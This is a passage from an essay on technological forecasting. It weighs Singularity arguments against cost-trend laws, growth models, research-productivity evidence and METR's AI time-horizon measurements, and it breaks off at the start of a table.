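Nielsen ran into this when he later tried to put numbers on Vinge's idea in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He multiplied the probabilities of three steps: human-level AI within 100 years, rapid self-improvement if that happens, and a complete transformation of the world if both happen. He thought a reasonable person could give the first two anything from 0.1 to 0.9 and the third anything from 0.2 to 0.9, so the result could range from 0.2 per cent to about 73 per cent. A commenter objected that adding another step with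 a similar range would lower the answer. Nielsen correctly replied that dividing a step in two cannot change its probability. But people who give every uncertain step a middling number will not adjust for the division, so their answer will depend on how many steps they list.

### What limits can settle

Gwern thinks a forecaster can safely call a technology impossible when a limit applies to every possible route to it, as the laws of thermodynamics do. Other impossibility proofs often matter less than they seem. Computer scientists proved that simplified versions of protein folding are intractable in the worst case, and some people concluded that nobody would solve the problem well. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins with high accuracy. The proofs were right, but they covered perfect answers for every conceivable protein, and biologists needed only good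 answers for real ones.

The same caution applies to one of Nielsen's examples, the Succinct Circuit Value problem. The task is to find the output of a circuit from a compressed description of it. A few hundred symbols can describe a circuit with more components than there are atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians have proved that no method solves every case efficiently on an ordinary computer. Nielsen extended this claim to quantum computers, which most experts would expect to be true but nobody has proved. In either case, the limit applies even to a superintelligence, but probably nobody would notice its effects.

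Chaos may matter more. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* illustrates this with the rule $x_t = x_{t-1}^2 - 1.9$, which repeatedly squares a number and subtracts 1.9. If the starting value is wrong by one part in ten billion, predictions remain usable for 49 steps. Measuring the starting value a million times more accurately extends this only to 74 steps. According to the paper, weather researchers have concluded for similar reasons that more data will never extend local forecasts beyond about 15 or 16 days. We can therefore predict with some confidence that a superintelligence will not be able to forecast whether it will rain on a particular street three months ahead.

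The paper then concludes that such machines would be only modestly better than people at planning, and are therefore unlikely to outsmart and manipulate us, as Bostrom feared they would. That seems too strong, because planners often don't need to predict a chaotic system if they can control it or protect themselves from it, just as people can mend a roof without knowing when it will rain.

Engineers regularly use predictions from limits, which some people dismiss as too abstract to guide action. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so designers have to let a rover handle emergencies by itself, however intelligent the controllers on Earth become. Another limit, that unknown quantum states cannot be copied, underlies a method Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard described in 1984 for sharing a secret key by sending quantum particles. An eavesdropper has to disturb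 the particles to learn anything, which gives her away. In principle the method is secure against an eavesdropper of any intelligence, but in 2010 researchers showed that they could secretly read keys from commercial systems by shining bright light into the detectors. They broke no law of physics, because the guarantee of security assumes ideal equipment and the commercial detectors fell short of it.

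We can sometimes rule out a combination of claims without knowing which of them is false. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, gives an example with four claims: primitive life has a fair chance of evolving into a civilisation like ours; such a civilisation will probably soon learn to build probes that copy themselves; it will then have a fair chance of colonising space; and we would notice if it reached us. If scientists found that life had arisen independently on Mars, life would presumably be common, and if all four claims were true, we should have seen colonists by now. We have not, so at least one of the claims would very probably be false. One of them concerns what our own civilisation will be able to do within a few hundred years, so finding such life on Mars would be evidence about our future.

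### From possible to actual

If people eventually do whatever is possible, known physics can also show what they will be able to do. Bostrom calls a version of this assumption the "Technological Completion Conjecture": if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines which parts fill first, but the whole box will fill if you keep pouring.

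The conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone to ever develop. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even as they continue other research. Bostrom doesn't claim to have ruled out either possibility, and suggests that people who find the conjecture plausible but not strictly true could look for the exceptions.

A forecaster who uses the conjecture needs a list of possible technologies. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed compiling one through "theoretical applied science", which uses established physical laws and computer simulation to study devices that nobody can build yet, as Tsiolkovsky had done for rockets. Drexler himself studied a strong form of nanotechnology, in which machines would assemble almost any product molecule by molecule. In 1997 Bostrom wrote that preliminary studies had found this compatible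 with all known physical principles. If so, the only remaining problem was how to build the first such machines without others to assemble them.

That problem has so far prevented it, and nearly thirty years later nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for work on carbon molecules, denied that one was possible, and he and Drexler argued about it in print in 2003 without reaching agreement. Experts can therefore disagree even about what physics permits, and when they do agree, the conjecture gives no date. A company that invested in molecular assemblers in 1997 could be right that they are possible and still lose its money because they arrive centuries later.

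A government might still find the conjecture useful. If it is roughly true, banning research on a dangerous technology will probably delay the technology rather than prevent it. Delay can be valuable because it can change the order in which capabilities arrive. For example, the world will be safer if it can already make vaccines in a few days when designing a new virus becomes easy. A health ministry can fund vaccine research now without knowing when either capability will arrive.

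## The case that rates of progress follow measurable trends

Bostrom's conjecture about what people will eventually be able to do gives no dates, and forecasters who work with measured trends try to supply them. They mostly accept Popper's point about new knowledge and do not claim to know which inventions will appear. They claim only that inventions often lower a product's cost at a fairly steady rate, so someone with twenty years of prices can estimate the price ten years from now. This approach applies the actuary's method to technology and directly challenges premise 4.

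### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil (2001) makes the most ambitious version of this case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argues that progress speeds up because people use the tools of one stage to make the tools of the next, much as biological evolution builds on its earlier results. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, and the growth rate itself then grows exponentially. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, produces exponential growth only until engineers have exhausted it. A new method then takes over, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm shift.

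His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The doubling time fell from about three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote, so the growth rate itself was rising. This acceleration continued through several changes of method, and he counted integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 but computing power to keep growing.

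He then made a much broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Treating each decade as if the rate at its end had applied throughout roughly reproduces his figure, giving 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. Nobody can check either figure, because there is no way to measure a "year of progress" as there is for instructions per second per dollar.

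The law is also hard to refute. If growth in a field slows, Kurzweil can say that one paradigm has run out and the next has not yet taken over. Unless he says how long such a gap may last, no slowdown would count against the law.

Kurzweil accepted premise 3 of the incomprehensibility argument, as he expected progress to become so fast that people without enhanced minds could not follow it. He rejected premise 4 because he thought people could already reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after that point, though in the 1980s he had found it hard to see past the arrival of superhuman machines.

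### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two narrower laws can be tested. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and researchers now use "Moore's law" for any cost that changes exponentially with time:

$$p_t = p_0e^{\mu t}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the cost in year $t$, and $\mu$ is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. If $\mu$ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5 per cent a year and halves in about seven years.

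The engineer Theodore Wright proposed the other law in 1936, for aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made, $x$, rather than on the date:

$$p = Bx^{-w}.$$

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$, so the cost falls by the same fraction each time. *A key feedback loop* reports that this fraction is about 20 per cent for solar panels, so $w$ is about 0.32. After ten doublings, a panel would cost about 11 per cent as much as it did at the start. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

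Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecasts whenever production grows exponentially. If $x = x_0e^{gt}$, Wright's law gives a cost that falls as $e^{-wgt}$, which is Moore's law with $\mu = -wg$. Solar power fits this pattern well. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by an average of 44 per cent a year for thirty years. That makes $g$ about 0.36, so Wright's law implies that the cost should have fallen by about 11 per cent a year. They put the actual fall at close to 10 per cent.

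The two laws give different forecasts when production growth slows. Suppose cumulative production of solar panels began to double every ten years instead of every two. Under Moore's law the cost would keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, but under Wright's law it would fall by only about 2 per cent a year. Wright's law also suggests that a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. The historical correlation between production and cost doesn't prove this, because people also buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Way and colleagues use Wright's law but acknowledge that production does not lower costs by itself. They treat cumulative production as a measurable stand-in for effort and research.

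### Forecasting the past

Almost any smooth curve can be made to fit old data, so the useful test of a law is whether it predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. Researchers can run this test without waiting decades by "hindcasting". They pick a past year, fit the law using only earlier data, forecast the later years, and compare the forecasts with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, most of them chemicals, computer hardware or energy, with between 10 and 39 years of data each. Wright's law did best. Moore's law came close behind, mainly because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula that used annual production instead of the cumulative total did worse over short periods. Another, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted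 past data well, but its extra adjustable parameter had also fitted chance variations in that data, and it forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison.

The same kind of curve described falling costs in computing, beer and basic chemicals, though computing costs fell much faster. The researchers also found that the size of the forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A planner will therefore usually gain more from checking how erratic a technology's costs have been than from choosing between Moore's law and Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a similar result from another set of hindcasts. When one law predicted too low a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

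### A random walk with drift

A planner also needs to know how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out by treating cost as a random walk with drift. Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$. Each year it changes by an average amount $\mu$, the drift, plus a random amount $n_t$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

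The random walk differs from a straight line drawn through the logarithms in how it treats shocks. Suppose a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels by 30 per cent. A forecaster using the line would expect the price to return to it, while one using the random walk would expect the price to resume its usual decline from the higher level. Under the random walk, shocks therefore accumulate, and forecasts become less accurate further into the future even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

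In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift by averaging the last $m$ yearly changes. If each year's noise is independent and has standard deviation $\sigma$, a forecast $\tau$ years ahead has two sources of error. The noise of the coming years adds up to a variance of $\sigma^2\tau$. The estimated drift has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, and because the forecaster multiplies the drift by $\tau$, its contribution is $\sigma^2\tau^2/m$. The variance of the forecast is the sum:

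$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

Over short periods, the first term accounts for most of the error. When the forecast covers a longer period than the historical record, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend accurately.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The table shows how widely the rates of decline differed. It also includes nuclear electricity, one of the 13 excluded technologies.

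| Technology | Years of data | Average change in log cost per year | Same, as a percentage of cost | Noise ($\sigma$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | −44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | −39% | 0.24 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | −10% | 0.15 |
| Beer (Japan) | 18 | −0.03 | −3% | 0.05 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | −2% | 0.02 |
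| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | +14% | 0.22 |

Technologies that improved faster were generally also more erratic, for reasons the researchers could only guess at.

They then made 6,391 hindcasts up to twenty years ahead, each using only the five preceding yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that good and bad years come in runs, so shocks in neighbouring years reinforce each other. When the researchers allowed for this with one extra number, the same for every technology, the predicted errors matched the observed ones closely. The match is partly built in because they chose that number to fit these same errors, but this did not guarantee that a single number would work at nearly every horizon from one year to twenty.

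### Whether the rates are rising

The hindcasts also bear on premise 1, that technological change accelerates. If growth rates were generally rising, forecasts that assume a constant rate would tend to underestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, where they had less data, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast.

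Longer records also improved the forecasts. Errors shrank as the researchers increased the record from four yearly changes to sixteen, roughly as one would expect if each technology had a fixed rate of progress. If rates were rising quickly, forecasters would have done better to use only the last few years of data.

This counts against acceleration as a general rule, but less strongly against Kurzweil's account of computing. In his account, the doubling time took about half a century to shrink from three years to one, and a change that gradual would be hard to detect in fifteen or twenty years of data. Farmer and Lafond note that longer records of computing suggest faster than exponential growth, and that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for periods of up to about fifty years, which is still longer than most plans cover.

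### What a planner can learn from a forecast

Consider a technology whose log cost has changed by an average of −0.10 a year, with noise of 0.15, over the last twenty yearly changes. These are close to the figures for solar modules. Ten years from now, the expected change in log cost is 10 × −0.10 = −1. Since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, the central forecast is that the technology will cost 37 per cent of what it costs today. The standard error is

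$$0.15\sqrt{10 + \frac{10^2}{20}} = 0.15\sqrt{15} \approx 0.58.$$

Moving 0.58 either side of −1 and converting back from logarithms gives a range of 21 to 66 per cent of today's cost, which should contain the outcome about two times in three. The table below compares this with the wider range from Farmer and Lafond's correction for runs of good and bad years. Both columns use the normal distribution, which slightly understates the extremes.

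| Cost in ten years, relative to today | Independent noise | With the correction for runs |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 37% | 37% |
| Range containing the outcome two times in three | 21–66% | 17–80% |
| Range containing the outcome 19 times in 20 | 12–115% | 8–169% |
| Chance that the cost at least halves | 70% | 65% |
| Chance that the cost is higher than today | 4% | 10% |

These ranges are too wide for setting a budget to the nearest tenth, but the forecast still shows that some outcomes are more likely than others. If an electricity company is considering a project that will be profitable only if the cost halves, it can see that the cost probably will halve, with about one chance in three that it won't. The company might buy the land now and wait a few years before ordering the equipment.

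The further ahead the forecast, the more certain it is that the technology will be cheaper than it is now, but the less certain it is by how much. With independent noise, the chance that it will be cheaper is 74 per cent for next year, 96 per cent for ten years ahead and 98 per cent for twenty. The chance rises because the drift grows in proportion to time, while the noise largely cancels out. The range of likely costs also gets much wider, and at twenty years the highest plausible cost is about forty times the lowest. All these figures assume that the underlying drift stays the same, and a lasting change in it would make them much less reliable.

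The same method can compare technologies. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and on average stayed at that price. Solar would reach the same price after $\ln 3/0.10$, or about eleven years, in 2024. More noise in either price would make this date less certain but not earlier or later.

### The solar forecasts

Solar power is the best-known success of this approach, largely because other forecasters did so badly. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams that build the energy models behind much climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6 per cent a year, and none was as high as 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year, which left it at about 20 per cent of its starting level after a decade, compared with 77 per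 cent under the average projection.

Many of these models included Wright's law, but their builders also limited how fast people could install panels and set "floor costs" below which prices could never fall. Actual prices fell below several of those floors. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* cites outdated data as another cause, and suggests that solar improved so quickly because panels are simple, modular and easy to mass-produce. That may be right, but Way and colleagues report that modularity explains only a small part of the difference in rates between technologies, so nobody could have used it alone to pick out solar in advance.

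Way and colleagues removed the floors and applied a version of Wright's law with error ranges to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. They estimated a 95 per cent chance that solar electricity would cost roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the world moves quickly away from fossil fuels. They also estimated an 80 per cent chance that this fast transition would cost less overall than continuing with fossil fuels.

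Their forecasts are conditional on how many panels the world installs, which they did not try to predict. A planner who must also predict installation faces more uncertainty than the published range shows. For example, if cumulative installation turns out to be a quarter of what the planner assumed, there will be two fewer doublings and the central forecast should be about 56 per cent higher. Forecasters usually estimate future installation by fitting an S-shaped curve, and Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves.

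It is too early to judge a 2050 forecast made in 2022, and a range whose top is twenty times its bottom will be hard to prove wrong. The evidence since then is mostly about the competing projections. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues, in *Are we too pessimistic?*, found that these still tended to be too high. According to pv magazine's summary, about half of the projections for 2050 were already level with current prices, and some were 30 per cent above them. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory cut its projection for 2050 by more than half between its 2015 and 2024 editions, but pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) reports that the projection still lags the fall in market prices.

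Farmer and Lafond wrote in 2015 that solar was likely to overtake its competitors within ten to twenty years. By 2025, according to Woodwell Climate Research Center's *Crucial industries could be uncompetitive without renewable power*, solar was the cheapest source of new power generation. That is at the early end of their range, although the comparison leaves out the cost of supplying power at night. It is also only one success, and the researchers chose solar as their example because its cost had already fallen so much.

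### Choosing what to measure

Chislenko's warning about quantities that are about to peak also applies to cost curves. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He thought a projection did not deserve to be called a law without an analysis of the mechanism behind it.

Hindcasting partly addresses this. The researchers made forecasts from every starting year, including years just before a curve flattened, so their error ranges already allow for flattening as often as it happened in their data. But the ranges apply only to technologies chosen without regard to their latest results. Suppose a technology's true drift is −0.10 and its noise is 0.15. About one time in six, luck alone will make its five-year average −0.17 or lower. An investor who searches many technologies for the steepest recent fall will tend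 to pick lucky ones and expect their costs to drop to 18 per cent of today's within ten years, when 37 per cent would be the better forecast.

Chislenko listed space travel among past enthusiasms, and forecasters have now returned to it. *From Sputnik to Starship* applies Wright's law to rocket launches and projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. Its central scenario assumes that the mass sent into orbit will keep growing at its average rate since 2010, a starting year chosen because costs appeared to fall faster with experience from then on. That change may be real, but Chislenko warned against starting a trend at the moment when things began to go well. The study also tests slower growth, based on a thirty-year average.

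### The technologies that are missing

Failed technologies rarely appear in the data. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they could find at least ten years of costs and production with no gaps, so a product abandoned after four years could not qualify. Farmer and Lafond also used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, and then tested forecasts made partway through that record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would be selected. Their results held when they removed half of the technologies at random, but this check cannot correct for bias in how the full set was chosen.

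The absence of failed technologies from the data matters most when forecasting new ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of new technologies survive for ten years and that 70 per cent of those survivors halve in cost. A new technology then has a 42 per cent chance of both surviving and halving in cost. The risk of failure is smaller for an established technology such as solar power, which has already survived its early years.

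Assuming that a technology will get cheaper can lead to large forecasting errors. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. According to Way and colleagues, the large majority of technologies have not become cheaper after inflation. Coal costs about what it did in 1890, because better mining has only made up for the loss of the most accessible seams. Rates of progress can still be predictable when they are zero, and a company that had planned on flat coal prices would have done well over the long run. But forecasters need a record of the particular technology before they can say whether it is one that gets cheaper, so they can say very little about a technology that nobody has sold yet.

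### When the trend is a target

Kurzweil mentions that Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, explained Moore's law differently, as "a set of industry expectations and goals." There is much truth in this. From the 1990s, chip companies jointly published roadmaps setting out what each part of the industry would have to achieve by which year. A company that made lenses for printing circuits knew when its customers would need better ones, and those customers designed their products assuming the lenses would be ready.

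These companies did the opposite of Scriven's contrary chooser. They knew the prediction and worked to make it come true, which made the trend more predictable while they kept it up. But such a trend depends on people continuing to pay for it. If each new generation of chips costs more to develop, the companies may decide that the next one isn't worth the money, even though it is physically possible. Forecasters should therefore watch the industry's budgets as well as the trend itself.

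Targets cannot fully explain steady progress, because costs also fell exponentially for products that had no comparable roadmap, such as acrylic fibre and Japanese beer. The steadiness of those trends probably comes more from the many small improvements that make them up. Moore's law for chips may still have been unusually regular, so people who now fit similar curves to the abilities of AI systems can't be sure those trends will be as steady.

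### What a cost curve leaves out

If people know how fast a technology's cost is falling, they can estimate when they will be able to afford a use they have already thought of. In 2013 dollars, solar capacity cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 ($256 at the time), so a five-kilowatt home system would have needed more than $9 million worth of panels. By 2013 the same capacity cost about $4,100. Someone in 1956 who had known the rate of decline in advance could have worked out roughly when ordinary households would be able to buy panels.

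She would have had much more trouble foreseeing what happened once millions of them did. On sunny days in places such as Germany and California, solar panels now sometimes produce so much electricity around noon that its wholesale price falls below zero, and generators pay others to take it. The owner of a power station designed to run all day needs to know about those hours, but even an accurate forecast of the cost of panels doesn't include them.

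## What happens to forecasts when the rate itself changes

Cost forecasts assume that a technology's average rate of change will stay the same. Sceptics object that the rate will eventually change, and their best-known example is population.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They found that one short formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7 per cent:

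$$N = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}.$$

Here $t$ is the year. As $t$ approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero, so the population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

The theory behind their formula was that a larger human population might live better and grow faster, because people can talk and cooperate. Fruit flies in a bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. When the three researchers let the growth rate depend on population and fitted the formula to the data, the rate was almost exactly proportional to population. This is Sandberg's equation with $\varphi$ close to 2, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains.

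"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, predicted when world population would become infinite if its growth kept following the same formula. It put the uncertainty in the date at 5.5 years, and calculated that Napoleon could have predicted it to within 30 years. The paper also argued for birth control, and joked that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

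| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual (approx.) | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 0.9% |

In 1980 there were more people than the formula predicted, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula was doing well. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, population was still ahead in 1994. But the growth rate had peaked in the late 1960s, and by 1980 it was clearly below the rate the formula predicted. Anyone checking the growth rate would have had about fifteen years' more warning than someone checking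 only the total.

The formula failed because women began to have fewer children, from about five each in the 1960s to fewer than two and a half now. More children survived, more girls went to school, and contraception became easier to get. The formula included none of these factors because it made growth depend only on population size. The margin of 5.5 years allowed for scatter in the old estimates, but not for the possibility that the formula would stop applying.

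A critic in 1960 could have worked out that the formula would have to fail by about 2002, when its growth rate passes 4 per cent a year, because hardly any population has grown much faster than that through births. She could not have worked out from this that it would actually fail more than thirty years earlier.

### Whether growth has been accelerating

Von Foerster's curve accelerates continuously. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) proposed that the growth rate stays steady for a long time and then jumps. Hanson fitted both kinds of curve to estimates of world output over two million years. The continuously accelerating curve missed the data by 10 per cent on average and went to infinity in 2004. A combination of three exponential modes missed by 1.7 per cent. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode and every 909 years in the farming mode.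 The industrial mode had a doubling time of 6.3 years, but it was taking over gradually. Hanson estimated that it would not contribute more to output than the older modes until about 2020.

Each mode was therefore between 140 and 250 times faster than the one before. If a fourth mode arrived and the pattern held, output would double in about two weeks. Later that year Hanson revised this to days, and said the evidence only "weakly" suggested it. The evidence is weak because three modes contain only two jumps. The possible dates for the next jump also varied with the assumptions. Some assumptions gave 1976 or 1996, which had already passed, and others gave dates from 2067 to 2120.

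Hanson tested his method using only data up to 1900. The three-mode model gave almost the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but put the changeover in about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that such models estimate growth rates better than they estimate when a changeover will happen.

Hanson estimated that the world economy was doubling about every 15 years in 2000, and he expected the doubling time to shorten as the industrial mode took over. But according to the economist David Roodman, the next doubling took from 2000 to 2019, about four years longer than it would have at the old rate.

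Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, went back to a continuously accelerating curve but added random shocks, so that an epidemic, say, could delay everything that followed. Leaving the shocks aside, his equation for world output $y$ is

$$\text{growth rate} = s\,y^{B} + \delta,$$

where $s$ and $\delta$ are constants and $B$ measures how strongly growth depends on size. Using data from 10,000 BCE, he estimated $B$ at 0.55. Since $\delta$ is tiny, the growth rate should rise by about 46 per cent each time output doubles. Most of the historical figures fell near the middle of the range that the fitted model predicted for them. From the output of 2019, the model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047.

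The estimate hardly depends on the uncertain ancient figures. When Roodman scaled them down or up by large factors, the median moved only to 2050 or 2043, respectively. Recent figures matter much more. When he stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031, so adding the next nineteen years of data made it sixteen years later. Since 1960, each new figure has fallen lower in its predicted range than the last, because growth has not sped up as the model implies it should. Von Foerster's formula had started to fail in the same way by 1980.

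Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could either speed up greatly or collapse, though he does not expect infinite output. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources, and output falls to zero just as it seems about to explode. This is a reasonable warning against treating the present growth rate as fixed, but a model that allows both outcomes is of little use to someone planning for 2047.

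Other economists think that productivity growth is slower than exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain, rises by roughly the same amount each year, so its percentage growth declines. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), found that this yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On this account, trend breaks do happen, but so rarely that a forecaster in most decades would have done well to ignore them.

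Growth by a constant amount and growth by a constant percentage are hard to tell apart quickly. Suppose productivity is now 100 and has just risen by 2. After ten years it will be 120 if it keeps rising by 2 a year and 122 if it rises by 2 percent a year. After fifty years it will be 200 or 269. A ten-year plan would work about equally well under either model, but the difference would matter to a pension fund.

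So premise 1, that technological change accelerates, is true of the past ten thousand years if output is a fair measure of technology, but it does not seem to be true of the past sixty. Particular technologies may have behaved differently, as computing did in Kurzweil's figures, and output leaves out much that people value. But defenders of the argument who cite the long record are relying mostly on changes that happened before anyone now alive was born.

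### What keeps a steady trend steady

A constant growth rate may itself depend on something that cannot continue. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}.$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that the density of transistors on computer chips grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014. Maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to percentage growth fell by 6.8 per cent a year. In the United States economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort over the same period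 to keep growing at the same rate.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity declined for corn, soybeans, wheat, new drugs and most of the companies in its sample. But cotton research became more productive on one of two measures, and the productivity of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling.

The choice of unit affects how this finding sounds. If we count transistors added instead of percentage growth, a chip researcher today contributes far more than one did in 1971. Bloom and his co-authors say that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentage growth is still the right measure for forecasting, because people who extend an exponential curve assume that it stays constant.

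They describe the decline with the equation

$$\frac{A'}{A} = \alpha A^{-\beta}S,$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. The number $\beta$ says how quickly progress makes further progress harder. They estimate it at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy.

The equation shows how chip density would have grown if the industry had stopped adding researchers. With $S$ fixed, a starting growth rate of 35 per cent and $A$ starting at 1, the solution is $A = (1 + 0.07t)^5$. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to 3.4 after ten years and 4.8 after twenty. Density would have risen about 80-fold in twenty years instead of about 1,100-fold.

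A forecaster tracking only density would have had no warning of this, so forecasters also need to watch the industry's budgets. Even the budgets would not have shown when the companies would stop paying.

This is consistent with Roodman's point that growth can accelerate even while each unit of research achieves less, as long as a larger economy supports enough additional research. For most of history, it did so through population growth. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This is von Foerster's loop, and it weakened when richer families began having fewer children. Whether growth will accelerate again depends largely on whether something else can replace those additional people.

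### Thorstad's objections

Artificial intelligence is the obvious candidate for changing the rate, since programs that do research could help design better programs. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve themselves explosively. He argues that this would require growth to stay extremely fast while intelligence rose by many orders of magnitude, and he uses von Foerster's population curve to show how easily fast growth can flatten out.

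He argues that defenders of such an unusual claim must supply very strong evidence. He also relies on the finding that ideas get harder to discover. He argues that this would hold for machines too, because the difficulty comes from the problems and not from the people working on them. The easier ideas are found first, which leaves the harder ones for any later researcher, human or machine.

He adds that physical limits and bottlenecks slow progress. If one tenth of a process cannot be made faster, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Research would go only twice as fast if AI systems did half of the work instantly and people still did the rest at their old speed. The share of work that machines do is therefore a poor measure of how much they speed up the work.

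His last objection is that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest increases in ability. The number of transistors on leading chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research that found exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasting and other tasks.

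The chess example is weaker than it looks because the shape of the progress depends on the measure. In the Elo system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly has exponentially growing odds against any fixed opponent. Chess gives no reason to think either measure better represents intelligence.

Thorstad's arguments give good reasons to doubt that self-improvement would keep accelerating for long. They apply much less to the next few years, and he grants that growth can be fast before the easy discoveries run out. A single tenfold speed-up would fall well short of a singularity but still ruin a ten-year plan. He also challenged his opponents to produce a measure of ability that had consistently grown exponentially. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has since published one.

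### The time horizon of AI systems

METR gives people and AI systems the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. It records how long skilled people need for each task, or estimates this when it has no reliable timings. It then fits a curve showing how an AI system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Such a curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

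where $t$ is how long the task takes a person and $k$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, and $h$ is called the 50 per cent time horizon. A system with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out, this doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours, and it usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

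METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave three doubling times for the horizon, depending on where the trend starts: 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. The table extends each trend from that point.

| Later model | Forecast, doubling in 196 days | Forecast, 131 days | Forecast, 89 days | METR's estimate (range) |
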